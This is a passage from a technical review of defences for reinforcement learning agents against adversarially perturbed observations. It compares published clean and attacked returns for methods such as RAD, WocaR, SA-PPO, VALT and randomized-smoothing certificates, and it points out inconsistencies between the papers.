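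The idea is sound, but these numbers support it only weakly. If six is the total number of attempts, a 5% success rate is impossible, because one success out of six is 17%. If six is the average per run, the attacker changed an average of 0.3 of RADIAL's actions per run, and at least 70% of runs had no changed actions. Those runs should still score about 22. To bring the overall average down to 4.16, the other 30% would have to average about −37. Belaire and colleagues describe the table as an example set and don't report how many runs it covers.

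They also varied the strength of two attacks that plan several steps ahead. RADIAL's scores fell faster as the attacks grew stronger, while CARRL kept some of its robustness and the regret-based methods did best. This fits the view that agents benefit from avoiding situations where one mistake is disastrous, which a rule for single decisions can only do indirectly.

### Simulated robots and a moving baseline

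RAD-PPO also controlled simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that is a standard test bed for continuous actions. CARRL can't be used there because it needs a list of actions to compare. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, RAD-PPO scored 4,426 with correct readings and at least 4,022 under attack, compared with 5,566 and −27 for ordinary PPO. Its clean return was 20% lower than ordinary PPO's, but its return under attack was much higher. RADIAL did almost as well under attack, scoring at least 3,911, and had a higher clean return than RAD-PPO, at 4,724.

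In the other two robot tasks, RAD-PPO's gains in clean return over ordinary PPO depended on a weak baseline. RAD-PPO earned 3,473 in Hopper against PPO's 2,741, a gain of 27%, and 4,743 against 3,635 in Walker2d, a two-legged walker, a gain of 30%. In a later paper from the same group, RAD-PPO's scores were the same, but ordinary PPO earned 4,128 in Hopper and 5,002 in Walker2d, so RAD-PPO's clean return was 16% lower in Hopper and 5% lower in Walker2d.

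Agents trained against one attacker can do well against that attacker but badly when the attack changes. Belaire and colleagues tested a policy of this kind, PA-ATLA-PPO, with random input errors, which are normally much milder than an attack. Its return in Hopper fell from 3,449 to 1,564. The return of RAD-PPO, which had not trained against any attacker, fell only from 3,473 to 3,415.

### The follow-up on counterfactual error

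Of the tested methods, the one most similar to the reduced-sensitivity rule also comes from that later paper, *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024). This method replaces the lowest nearby reward with the average reward over the states that could have produced the observation. The new gap is the reward at the observation minus this average, again added up over time. The agent has to estimate how likely each state is, and the paper offers two ways to do this.

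The first, A2B, gives a state more weight the more the policy's actions there would differ from its actions at the observation, because an attacker has the most to gain from hiding such a state. The second, A3B, also gives a state less weight if a different false observation would have disrupted the agent much more, because the attacker would probably have used that one instead. A3B finds the most disruptive alternative with a 50-step gradient search.

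In the version for discrete actions, the agent chooses the action with the highest

Q(o, a) − λ · gap(o, a).

This rule has the same form as the reduced-sensitivity rule, but λ has a different effect. At λ = 0 the agent follows the ordinary DQN rule. For a single step, λ = 1 replaces the reward at the observation with the average over possible states, which is still no more cautious than the worst case. Everett and colleagues' rule starts at the worst case, and raising λ makes the agent more cautious than that. The follow-up's main experiments used λ = 0.2 and none went above 0.5, so they didn't test the levels of caution that the reduced-sensitivity rule produces.

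It did vary the penalty's weight, which makes it one of the few sources on how such a penalty trades return on clean inputs for return under attack. A separate PPO agent was trained on HalfCheetah at each weight. The attack, MAD, searches for readings that change the policy's action as much as possible.

| λ | Clean return | Attacked return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5,620 | 4,897 |
| 0.19 | 5,578 | 4,971 |
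| 0.2 | 5,538 | 4,986 |
| 0.21 | 5,557 | 5,002 |
| 0.3 | 4,994 | 4,731 |
| 0.5 | 4,286 | 4,021 |

Ordinary PPO earned a clean return of 5,794 and a return of 1,491 under this attack. A weight of 0.1 therefore lowered the clean return by 3% and more than tripled the attacked return. Raising the weight to about 0.2 increased the attacked return by another 2% and lowered the clean return by another 1%. Beyond that, both returns fell. At 0.5, the clean return was 23% lower than at 0.2, and the attacked return was 19% lower. The table covers a single task, and in HalfCheetah the penalty is applied during training rather than when the agent chooses an action. But the pattern is the same as with CARRL's radius, where a little caution helps a lot and too much lowers the return with or without an attack.

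At λ = 0.2, A3B beat RAD in almost every comparison. In Pong it kept at least 20.8 of its 21 points, while RAD-DRN kept 14. In RoadRunner it scored 44,290 without an attack and at least 41,001 under attack. Averaging over likely states seems to work better than using the lowest nearby reward, which may belong to a state that is very unlikely to be the true one.

The differences shrink under a stronger attack, PA-AD, which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find the most damaging sequence of false readings. Each number in the table is the return under this attack.

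| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | −388 | 427 | 167 | −121 |
| RADIAL | 3,441 | 3,703 | 2,288 | 2,567 |
| WocaR | 4,148 | 3,895 | 2,387 | 2,779 |
| RAD | 4,233 | 3,864 | 2,403 | 2,756 |
| A3B | 4,478 | 4,931 | 2,580 | 3,205 |

RAD and WocaR are within about 2% of each other in all four tasks, so the regret-based penalty had no clear advantage over training on worst-case returns. A3B has the best score in each column, but its lead is large only in Walker2d and Ant. Protected, a method that can switch between several policies from one run to the next, did better than A3B in three tasks when it had many practice runs against the same attacker. Few real systems could practice this way, because learning how an attacker behaves could involve repeated failures, such as car crashes.

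### Who ran the comparisons

Members of one research group designed RAD and A3B and ran all of these comparisons. Their two papers also aren't separate tests of the older methods, because many of the scores are identical even though the papers describe the attacks differently. For CARRL in BankHeist, both papers report scores of 849 without an attack, 830 under one attack and 790 under another. The first paper attributes the 830 to a trained attacker and the 790 to a gradient attack with a radius of 5/255, or about 0.02. The follow-up attributes the 830 to MAD and gives a radius of 0.1 for the 790. At least one set of descriptions must be wrong, so it's unclear how large an attack these scores represent.

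No independent team appears to have repeated the tests of CARRL, RAD or A3B, but two have re-tested RADIAL and WocaR. Li and colleagues used the published RADIAL networks for video games, but had to retrain WocaR because its official code sets up the games differently. Scores for the same game are therefore not always comparable across papers.

In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) searched much more thoroughly for damaging attacks. They trained 2,328 attackers with different settings against each method in each task. The table shows the clean return followed by the lowest return under any of three kinds of attack. The version in the last column adds a penalty for changing the action when the input changes. Li and colleagues describe this penalty as part of WocaR, so that version is probably the fairer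 one to compare.

| Task | RADIAL | WocaR without the penalty | WocaR with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 4,054 → 4,028 | 5,666 → −89 | 4,786 → 4,397 |
| Hopper | 3,487 → 859 | 3,317 → 596 | 3,147 → 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 3,114 → 543 | 6,403 → 185 | 4,800 → 4,444 |

RADIAL held up better in HalfCheetah than in the PA-AD comparison above, but worse in Hopper, where its reward was 859 instead of 2,288, and in Walker2d, where it was 543 instead of 3,703. Andam and colleagues trained their own policies, so the number of attackers may not explain the whole difference. But gaps this large for the same method suggest that a ranking based on a few attackers may change when the search covers more of them. CARRL, RAD and A3B have not yet been tested with such a search.

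## Experiments that train networks to respond less to their inputs

Both of Everett and colleagues' rules choose more carefully among a trained network's actions without changing the network. Most later work changes the network by adding a penalty during training when a small input error would change its output, so the trained network responds less to such errors. The agent then chooses actions in the usual way, without computing bounds while it runs.

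The difference matters for actions with a wide range of values. In the overtaking example, the reduced-sensitivity rule avoids overtaking partly because that action's value ranges from 0.30 to 0.95. If the range is wide because the network is erratic, training can narrow it, and the agent can then overtake. But if overtaking is dangerous at some positions of the other car, a network trained to respond less may give overtaking the same value at every position, which hides the danger.

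### The penalties for PPO, DDPG and DQN

Zhang and colleagues proved that an attack can do only limited damage if it barely changes the action probabilities. So they added a penalty for changes in these probabilities to three learning algorithms, and labeled the new versions "SA", for state-adversarial.

In PPO with continuous actions, the network outputs an average action μ(s), and the agent adds random variation with standard deviation σ. For each state s visited in training, the penalty is

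largest value, over all ŝ in the perturbation set, of ½ · (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / σ²,

summed over the components of the action. If an input error can shift the average steering angle by 2 degrees and σ is 4 degrees, the penalty is 0.125. A shift of 4 degrees gives 0.5. The algorithm multiplies the penalty by a weight κ and adds it to the usual training loss.

DDPG trains a network that outputs one exact action for each input, so the distance between the action probabilities for two inputs is always 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues instead treat each action as if it had a little noise added, which makes the penalty proportional to the distance between the two actions.

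For a DQN, let a* be the action with the highest Q-value at the true state. The penalty is the larger of −c and

the highest value of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*), over all ŝ in the set and all other actions a,

where c is a small positive number. Take c = 0.1 and the two earlier roads, with a true distance of 20 metres. In heavy rain, changing lane is worth 3 less than staying at every distance, so the penalty is already at its minimum of −0.1 and training leaves the network alone, although both actions have a width of 4. On the dry road, changing lane is better by 0.05 at 18 metres. The penalty is 0.05, and training pushes the network to prefer staying there too, although both widths are small. Width by itself therefore makes no difference to SA-DQN's penalty.

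All three penalties depend on the worst ŝ in the set. A gradient search can look for it but may miss it. For PPO, the search also needs added randomness, because it would otherwise start at ŝ = s, where the penalty is flat, and never move. Alternatively, methods related to Fast-Lin can compute an upper bound on the penalty, and the network is trained to lower that bound. This is slower than using a search. On one graphics card, an ordinary DQN took about 15 hours to train, SA-DQN with a search about 40, and SA-DQN with bounds about 50.

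The penalty also has to be introduced gradually. The DQNs trained for 1.5 million steps without it, and the radius then grew from zero to its final value over the next 4 million steps.

### Clean and attacked returns in the original tests

The table shows the clean return followed by the return under attack. For PPO and DDPG, the second number is the lowest return across five attacks. The PPO agents in the last column used the search, and the DDPG and DQN agents used bounds.

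| Algorithm | Task | Radius | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 → 734 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| PPO | Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 → 914 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
| PPO | Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 → 884 | 6,624 → 6,074 |
| DDPG | Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 → 606 | 3,128 → 1,202 |
| DDPG | Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 → 790 | 4,540 → 1,986 |
| DDPG | Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 → 142 | 2,254 → 1,820 |
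| DQN | Pong | 1/255 | 21 → −21 | 21 → 21 |
| DQN | Freeway | 1/255 | 34 → 0 | 30 → 30 |
| DQN | BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,308 → 56 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

The penalty raised the return under attack in every row of the table, but the remaining loss varied a lot. The Humanoid agent, which controls a simulated human body, lost only 8% of its return under attack, while the Hopper agent trained with PPO still lost 60%.

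In the video games, training with bounds also let Zhang and colleagues prove that many actions could not change. The certified share of actions was 1.000 in Pong and Freeway, 0.984 in BankHeist and 0.475 in RoadRunner. The RoadRunner agent scored about 44,700 with or without an attack, so the uncertified half of its actions seems to have been mostly safe too.

In Freeway, the agent trained with the search scored higher than the agent trained with bounds when there was no attack (33.9 against 30) but lower under attack (23.7 against 30). In RoadRunner, the search-trained agent did worse in both cases, scoring 34,032 without an attack and 20,402 under attack.

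A cruder approach is to attack the agent during training and let it adapt. This mostly failed in these tests. A PPO agent for Hopper attacked on half its training steps earned a reward of 174 when tested without an attack, and one attacked on every step earned 6. In Pong, a DQN agent attacked on half its training frames scored 10.1 when tested without an attack and −21 with one.

### Why the clean return sometimes rises

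The Humanoid agent's clean return rose by 26%. This is unlikely to be chance, because Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with and without the penalty, and those with it were consistently better. The Humanoid policy has 376 inputs and is hard to train. Penalizing changes in the network's outputs may stop it from fitting accidental patterns in its limited experience, as other forms of regularization do.

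The size of the gain depends on the baseline. With published settings, ordinary PPO reached a return of about 2,000 on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues searched for better settings and raised this to about 5,000, while agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with either set. Without this search, the penalty would have seemed to triple the clean return.

The DDPG results probably reflect a weak baseline too. The penalty more than doubled the clean return in Walker2d, but only to about the level of ordinary PPO. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) judge in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that DDPG doesn't perform adequately on the standard simulated robots. In Hopper, where ordinary DDPG worked well, the penalty lowered the clean return by 5%.

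An agent's average reward can also rise because it fails less often. The ordinary PPO agent for Hopper had a standard deviation of 542 across 50 test runs, while an agent trained with bounds averaged 3,704 with a standard deviation of 2. This second agent seems almost never to fall, though it may not hop any faster on a good run.

### RADIAL and WocaR

RADIAL, which limits the training loss under input errors, builds a pessimistic version of that loss from computed bounds on the network's outputs.

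In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue that steady outputs are not enough to make an agent robust. In their example, an agent can take two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes get it home when nothing interferes, and a penalty can make the policies for both equally steady. But even a slight change of direction near the bomb is fatal, so the agent also has to learn to take the other route.

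Their method, WocaR, therefore trains a second value network that assumes attacks at every later step:

Q_w(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′) ],

where r is the immediate reward and A(s′) contains every action that an attacker could make the agent take in the next state s′. Suppose that in s′ braking is worth 10 and accelerating 4, that the agent would normally brake, and that the reward now is 1. If some allowed error could make it accelerate, the worst-case value is 1 + 0.99 · 4 = 4.96. If none could, the value is 10.9. The Q-values that CARRL bounds treat all later readings as correct, so they miss this difference.

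For a DQN, WocaR computes A(s′) from the same kind of bounds as CARRL. An action belongs to the set if its upper bound is above every other action's lower bound. In the overtaking example, the highest lower bound is 0.40, for following. Stopping is worth at most 0.30, so an attacker might cause the car to overtake or follow, but not to stop. Loose bounds can only add actions to the set, which makes the estimate more pessimistic.

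The agent then learns from a combination of its ordinary and worst-case values. This method resembles the downside-only penalty from decision theory more than the reduced-sensitivity rule, because it never penalizes an action for having a high best-case value.

WocaR also keeps the smoothing penalty but multiplies it by a weight for each state, equal to the state's highest Q-value minus its lowest. At 20 metres, this weight is 3 on the rainy road and 0.05 on the dry one. WocaR therefore weights the penalty for changing the action 60 times as heavily in the rain, where a mistake would lose 60 times as much value. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle.

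Liang and colleagues tested all these methods on PPO with much stronger attacks than in the 2020 experiments. For each kind of attack that uses reinforcement learning, they trained 100 attackers and kept the worst result. The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under any attack.

| Task | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 2,512 | 4,724 → 2,674 | 6,032 → 4,269 |
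| Hopper | 3,167 → 160 | 3,705 → 856 | 3,740 → 1,439 | 3,616 → 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 804 | 4,487 → 1,042 | 5,251 → 1,395 | 4,156 → 2,722 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −2,580 | 4,292 → −1,296 | 5,076 → 1,544 | 5,596 → 3,164 |

In these experiments, smoothing reduced clean return. SA-PPO lost 49% of its clean return in HalfCheetah and 25% in Ant, a four-legged robot. WocaR lost 15% and 2%, and it had the highest return under attack in all four tasks. WocaR became less robust when Liang and colleagues removed the smoothing penalty, but they attribute most of its advantage to the worst-case value. Adding the state weights to SA-PPO also made it more robust.

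The advantage depends partly on how long the agents trained. In Walker2d, RADIAL's return was 5,251 after its recommended training, which was twice as long as WocaR's, but only 2,143 when both trained for the same number of steps. A comparison at equal training length would have made RADIAL appear to halve the clean return.

In the video games, WocaR's lead was smaller at the original radius and grew with stronger attacks. At a radius of 3/255, three times the original, the lowest score in BankHeist was 754 for WocaR, 508 for RADIAL and 489 for SA-DQN. In RoadRunner, even WocaR's score dropped from 44,156 to 8,239.

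One of these results conflicts with the 2020 certificates. Zhang and colleagues proved that no attack of radius 1/255 could change any action of their Freeway agent in the games they tested, so its score of 30 could not fall. Liang and colleagues report that SA-DQN's score fell from the same 30 to 20.1 under an attack of that radius. Both can't be true of the same network in the same games. Liang and colleagues may have trained a new network that lacked the certificate. If so, the guarantee doesn't carry over from one training run to the next.

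### Limits on sensitivity built into the network

A designer can also limit sensitivity through the network's structure. A network has Lipschitz constant L if an input change of size ε never changes its output by more than Lε. SortRL uses a policy network whose neurons sort their inputs by size and then take a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values total at most 1. Neither step can enlarge the largest change in any input, so L is at most 1 for the box-shaped set, whatever the network learns. As with the action gap, an error of ε can't change the chosen action if its score is more than 2ε above every other action's.

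Limiting L guarantees little unless training also widens the best action's lead in score over the other actions, because a policy network's scores have no fixed scale. Dividing every score by ten makes L ten times smaller, but it shrinks the lead by the same factor and leaves every choice unchanged.

Q-values do have a fixed scale, because they represent actual returns. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2019 proposal by Russo and Proutiere to penalize the Lipschitz constant of a DQN. Of the training methods here, this comes closest to reducing width. If every Q-value changes by at most L per metre and the reading can be off by ε metres, every action's width is at most 2Lε. The reduced-sensitivity rule would then give up at most 2λLε of worst-case value.

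A limit that is too low makes the network wrong about real dangers. Suppose that staying in lane is worth 0 when the car ahead is at 18 metres and 6 when it is at 19, while changing lane is worth 2 at both distances. A network limited to L = 0.5 per metre can't represent the jump from 0 to 6. Its largest error is smallest when it estimates the value of staying as 2.75 at 18 metres and 3.25 at 19. With those estimates, the car would stay in lane at 18 metres, because 2.75 is more than 2, although staying is really worth 0. Its decision sensitivity would still be zero, and the certificate on its action would still be valid.

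### Virtual attackers and the figures from 2025

The agents in the 2020 and 2022 robot experiments mostly used PPO, which discards experience soon after collecting it. Nakanishi and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores and reuses experience. Their SAC agents needed 0.5 to 3 million steps, while most of the PPO agents in their comparison needed 5 to 10 million.

Agents that learn from stored experience are hard to train against a learned attacker, because the attacker needs fresh experience with a fixed agent and the agent keeps changing. In virtual alternative training (VALT), the method of Nakanishi and colleagues, the attacker uses the agent's own value network, with the sign reversed, to find the false readings that do the most harm. The attacker doesn't need to learn its own values because whatever it gains, the agent loses.

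The attacker doesn't always choose the very worst reading. In one version, VALT-SOFT, it shows the agent a false state s̃ with probability proportional to

exp(−V(s, s̃) / T),

where V(s, s̃) is the value of acting on s̃ when the true state is s. The temperature T sets how strongly the attacker favours harmful readings. With T = 4, the setting for Walker2d and Ant, suppose there are two possible readings, which lead to values of 10 and 6. The attacker picks the worse one 73% of the time, and the agent's expected value is about 7.1. As T approaches zero, it always picks the worse one. The other version, VALT-EPS, mixes random errors with the worst error that a short gradient search can find, and shifts towards the latter as training goes on.

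Nakanishi and colleagues tested the agents under nine kinds of attack. The columns marked "penalty" show agents trained with the smoothing penalty of Zhang and colleagues, and the last number in each cell is again the lowest return under attack.

| Task | SAC | SAC, penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT | PPO, penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 → −51 | 6,350 → 2,026 | 6,027 → 4,647 | 5,881 → 3,584 | 5,613 → 2,839 |
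| Hopper | 3,199 → 2,979 | 3,237 → 2,947 | 3,297 → 3,212 | 3,228 → 2,986 | 3,617 → 1,528 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 → 337 | 5,840 → 5,180 | 5,901 → 3,442 | 5,604 → 4,981 | 4,323 → 281 |
| Ant | 6,583 → −1,953 | 6,790 → 68 | 6,332 → 1,487 | 6,719 → 2,757 | 5,543 → 3,196 |

In Walker2d, SAC with the 2020 penalty had the highest return under attack of any method, and the penalty barely reduced its return without attack. This is the best evidence that a policy can be made less sensitive with little loss of normal performance. In Ant, PPO with the same penalty did best under attack. VALT had the highest returns under attack in HalfCheetah and Hopper, but in Hopper ordinary SAC already kept 93% of its return under attack, so there was little room for improvement.

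The learning algorithm matters as much as the defence. With the penalty, the lowest return in Walker2d was 5,180 for SAC and 281 for PPO. In Ant, PPO's lowest return was higher than SAC's.

HalfCheetah shows the clearest conflict between clean return and return under attack. Ordinary SAC runs very fast and earns 10,985 with correct readings, but its return collapses under attack. Adding the smoothing penalty to VALT-EPS lowered its clean return from 7,313 to 6,027 and raised its return under attack from 2,416 to 4,647. Fast running may depend on precise readings. The radius of 0.15, three times the one in Walker2d, may also contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation because the penalty didn't lower SAC's clean return in Ant, where the radius is also 0.15.

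Even in HalfCheetah, the same penalty lowers the score by different amounts in different experiments. The loss was 42% for SAC, 49% for PPO in the tests by Liang and colleagues, and only 5% for PPO in the tests by Nakanishi and colleagues. The PPO agents that lost 5% could remember earlier observations, which Nakanishi and colleagues think made them more robust. Their ordinary PPO agent also started from a lower score, 5,917 compared with 7,117 in the tests by Liang and colleagues.

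Smoothing doesn't always help a method that already trains against an attacker. In Walker2d, it cut VALT-EPS's lowest attacked return from 3,442 to 323. In Ant, however, it raised VALT-SOFT's clean return from 3,293 to 6,719 and its attacked return from 74 to 2,757. Ant has 111 inputs, which give an attacker many ways to mislead the agent, and without smoothing the agent apparently couldn't learn to cope. This is another way a penalty can raise the clean return. For each task, the main comparison uses whichever version of VALT performed better under attack, which makes VALT look somewhat better than it would if the designer had to choose a version in advance.

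The same experiments suggest that an agent with pessimistic values must also use that pessimism while it trains. When the value network assumed attacks but the policy learned only from correct observations, VALT-EPS earned a clean return of 3 in Ant. WocaR's worst-case values also failed with SAC, and training collapsed in all four tasks as the radius grew. This fits the earlier pole-balancing result, where caution worked best when used both during and after training. Everett and colleagues apply their rules to a network that has already been trained, so the rules can't make its training collapse.

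### How the penalty weight changes the result

Zhang and colleagues report that raising κ in SA-PPO can tighten the guaranteed limits on its actions but reduce performance. They don't quantify this tradeoff. Nakanishi and colleagues tried six smoothing weights from 1 to 300 for SAC. They found one that worked well both with and without attacks in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but not in HalfCheetah. They settled on 300 for HalfCheetah, where stronger smoothing made training unstable and further lowered the return without attacks.

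Liang and colleagues ran the most thorough search, training WocaR agents in three tasks with 40 different weights, between 0 and 1, on the worst-case value. Higher weights raised the worst return and lowered the clean return, while weights near zero produced agents much like ordinary ones. In the follow-up to RAD, by contrast, increasing the penalty beyond a certain point lowered both returns. WocaR's weight may not go high enough to reach that point.

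### How well the results hold up

The table compares three tests of WocaR: the original by Liang and colleagues, a 2025 test by Nakanishi and colleagues, and a 2026 test by Andam and colleagues.

| Task | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 → 4,269 | 4,388 → 1,566 | 4,786 → 4,397 |
| Hopper | 3,616 → 2,390 | 3,689 → 1,575 | 3,147 → 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 → 2,722 | 4,579 → 3,791 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
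| Ant | 5,596 → 3,164 | 5,501 → −637 | not tested |

The clean returns mostly agree to within about 15%, except in HalfCheetah, but the attacked returns often differ widely. In Ant, WocaR was the most robust method in 2022 but had a negative attacked return in 2025. Testing against more attackers can't explain every difference, because Andam and colleagues searched the most thoroughly for damaging attacks and still got the highest attacked returns in two of their three tasks. Each team trained its own agents, and one training run can produce a much more fragile agent than another. Nakanishi and colleagues trained eight agents per method and tested the median one over 20 runs, and some of their averages have standard deviations above 2,000. A difference of a few hundred points between two defences is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

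### Attacks that leave part of the reward within reach

Training under attack fails when the attack is so strong that the agent can no longer learn the task. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. If there is another route, the agent learns to take it when strong attacks occur near the bridge, but if the bridge is the only way across, the agent learns nothing from these attacks because no policy could succeed.

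The method therefore adjusts the attack's strength in each situation. It requires that an agent adapted to the attack could still achieve at least

worst-case value + ρ · (clean value − worst-case value),

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, ρ = 0.6 allows only attacks that leave at least 68 within reach. In practice, a network predicts the return for each attack strength, and the algorithm uses the predictions to choose how hard to attack. It allows some stronger attacks as well, so that the predictions stay accurate across the whole range.

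Like λ, ρ controls how much clean value the agent will give up for safety. The paper shows that, to a close approximation when attacks are small, training makes the agent switch to a safer action only if the gain in worst-case value exceeds ρ/(1 − ρ) times the loss in clean value. At ρ = 0.6, the safer action must gain more than 1.5 points of worst-case value for each point of clean value lost. The reduced-sensitivity rule has no such condition and can choose an action that lowers both values.

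The experiments started from a SAC agent that could already run in HalfCheetah and continued its training under attack for 30 million steps. Values of ρ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well only near that strength. Agents trained at random strengths were protected over a wider range, but the agent trained with ρ = 0.6 earned more reward than they did, both without an attack and at every strength tested. The paper covers one task, with three training runs per setting. It compares the method only with training at fixed and random strengths, so we don't yet know whether it beats a smoothing penalty or VALT.

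## What certified guarantees add and what they cost

A certificate holds against every attack in the assumed set, including ones that nobody has tried. Researchers certify results at different levels:

- that no allowed error changes an action, as Zhang and colleagues do for their DQNs
- that an action's value stays above a bound, as in CARRL's per-decision certificate
- that the return of a whole episode stays above a bound.

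Designers usually care most about the return, which is also the hardest to certify. If every action in a run has a certificate, the run goes exactly as it would have without an attack. If even one action lacks a certificate, the attacker may be able to change it and lead the agent to states that the certificates along the original run don't cover. Certifying the return then requires checking every possible branch. In BankHeist, Zhang and colleagues certified 98.4% of their agent's actions, which leaves about 16 uncertified actions in a run of 1,000. If the attacker can choose between two actions at each, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 runs to check, not counting those created by new uncertified actions on the other branches.

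Many of these branches may be harmless. In Pong, it hardly matters what the paddle does while the ball is moving away.

### Certifying the return by adding noise

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return without following the branches. Their method works with any policy:

1. At every time step, the software adds random bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ to each component of the observation. The agent acts on this noisy version.
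2. Engineers run the agent this way for thousands of episodes without an attack and estimate p, the probability that it succeeds.
3. A formula converts p into a lower limit on the probability of success under attack:

probability of success ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. B is the limit on the attacker's total error over the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared errors. If p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) = 2.33, and the agent is guaranteed to succeed at least 91% of the time when B = σ, 63% when B = 2σ and 25% when B = 3σ.

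To see why this works, suppose the car ahead is 20 metres away and the noise added to the distance reading has a standard deviation of 2 metres. The agent's reading is then drawn from a bell curve centred on 20. An attacker who adds 1 metre moves the centre to 21, but the two curves overlap heavily, so the attack only makes some readings more likely and others less likely. The agent is most vulnerable if it succeeds whenever the noisy reading is below some cutoff. If it succeeds with probability p = 0.99 without an attack, the cutoff is 2.33 standard deviations above the centre, and an attack of size B moves the centre B/σ standard deviations closer to the cutoff.

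Over an episode, the attacker can watch the agent's actions, infer something about the noise and adapt. The combined readings then no longer follow a shifted bell curve, so the existing proof for image classifiers does not apply. Kumar and colleagues prove that the same formula still holds, provided the attacker chooses each error before the software draws that step's noise. No adaptive attacker can push the probability of success below the level that an attacker could reach in the worst possible game by using the whole budget on one component of the first observation.

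The formula also covers returns that take many values. In cartpole, the agent earns one point for each step that the pole stays up, so its average return is the sum of its chances of keeping the pole up through each step. If the agent lasts all 200 steps in 99% of episodes without an attack, each of these chances is at least 99%. Under an attack with B = σ, each is still at least 90.7%, so the average return is guaranteed to be at least 181.

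### Choosing the amount of noise

More noise makes B/σ smaller, but it also makes the task harder and lowers p. The table uses invented clean success rates to show how these effects combine.

| Noise σ | Clean success | Guaranteed at B = 0.2 | Guaranteed at B = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99% | 63% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 74% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 63% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 50% | 40% |

A larger budget raises the best noise level, which lowers clean success. When the budget to protect against rises from 0.2 to 0.4, clean success drops from 95% to 80%. Kumar and colleagues train their agents with the noise, which should reduce this loss.

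Kumar and colleagues tested the method on cartpole, Freeway, a one-round version of Pong and Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. In cartpole and Pong, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under attack. The smoothed agents earned much more under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Either the certificates are loose for these games or the attack was weak, since it had to plan without knowing the noise. Kumar and colleagues also construct a game in which the attacker reaches the limit exactly, so any tighter guarantee would have to use facts about the particular game.

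The certificate is also statistical. If the policy succeeds in all 10,000 test episodes, this shows with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.9997. With that bound, the guarantee falls to 50% when the budget reaches about 3.4σ.

Long episodes are a problem because one budget has to cover every step. In the earlier cartpole tests, the attacker could shift four readings by 0.075 at each of 200 steps, which adds up to a budget of 0.075 · √800, or about 2.1. The largest noise that Kumar and colleagues tried in cartpole was 0.8. Even if an agent succeeded 99% of the time with that much noise, its guaranteed success rate against this budget would be only 37%. However, the guarantee also covers an attacker who uses the whole budget at one critical step, which a guarantee with a fixed radius at each step does not.

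The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points. The formula allows for games in which one early error ruins everything that follows, even though each round of Pong starts almost afresh. Attacking each of 21 rounds as strongly as a single round takes about √21 ≈ 4.6 times the budget, so the agent would have to tolerate about 4.6 times the noise to keep the same guarantee.

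### Certifying single actions with noise

CROP, a framework that Wu and colleagues published in 2022, also uses noise to certify single actions. As *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* describes, it averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation, and the agent picks the action with the highest average. These averages can't change abruptly, even if the network's own Q-values do. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the choice can't change unless the error is larger than

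(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, this certified radius is about 0.03. The radius includes a factor of one half because an error can lower the best action's value and raise the runner-up's at the same time.

CROP bounds the return either statistically, from noisy runs, or by searching through the branches that an attacker could cause. The search gives tighter bounds, but the number of branches can grow very quickly.

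### A large certified radius on a bad policy

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) measures certified radii for four robots that share an 8-by-8 grid and one policy network. Each robot sees only nearby cells. The policy runs on many noisy copies of the robot's observation, and the robot takes the most common action. The certificate applies to this majority vote. If the winning action gets a share p of the votes, no observation error smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the outcome.

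Some of the policies were trained with MACER, an extra term that rewards a large certified radius. The table shows success rates without the vote and the average certified radius of the vote. The "worst attack" column gives the lowest success rate across 21 attack settings.

| Training | Clean | Worst attack | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Training under attack | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
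| Training under attack, then MACER while the robots practise | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Copying the attack-trained policy, with MACER | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

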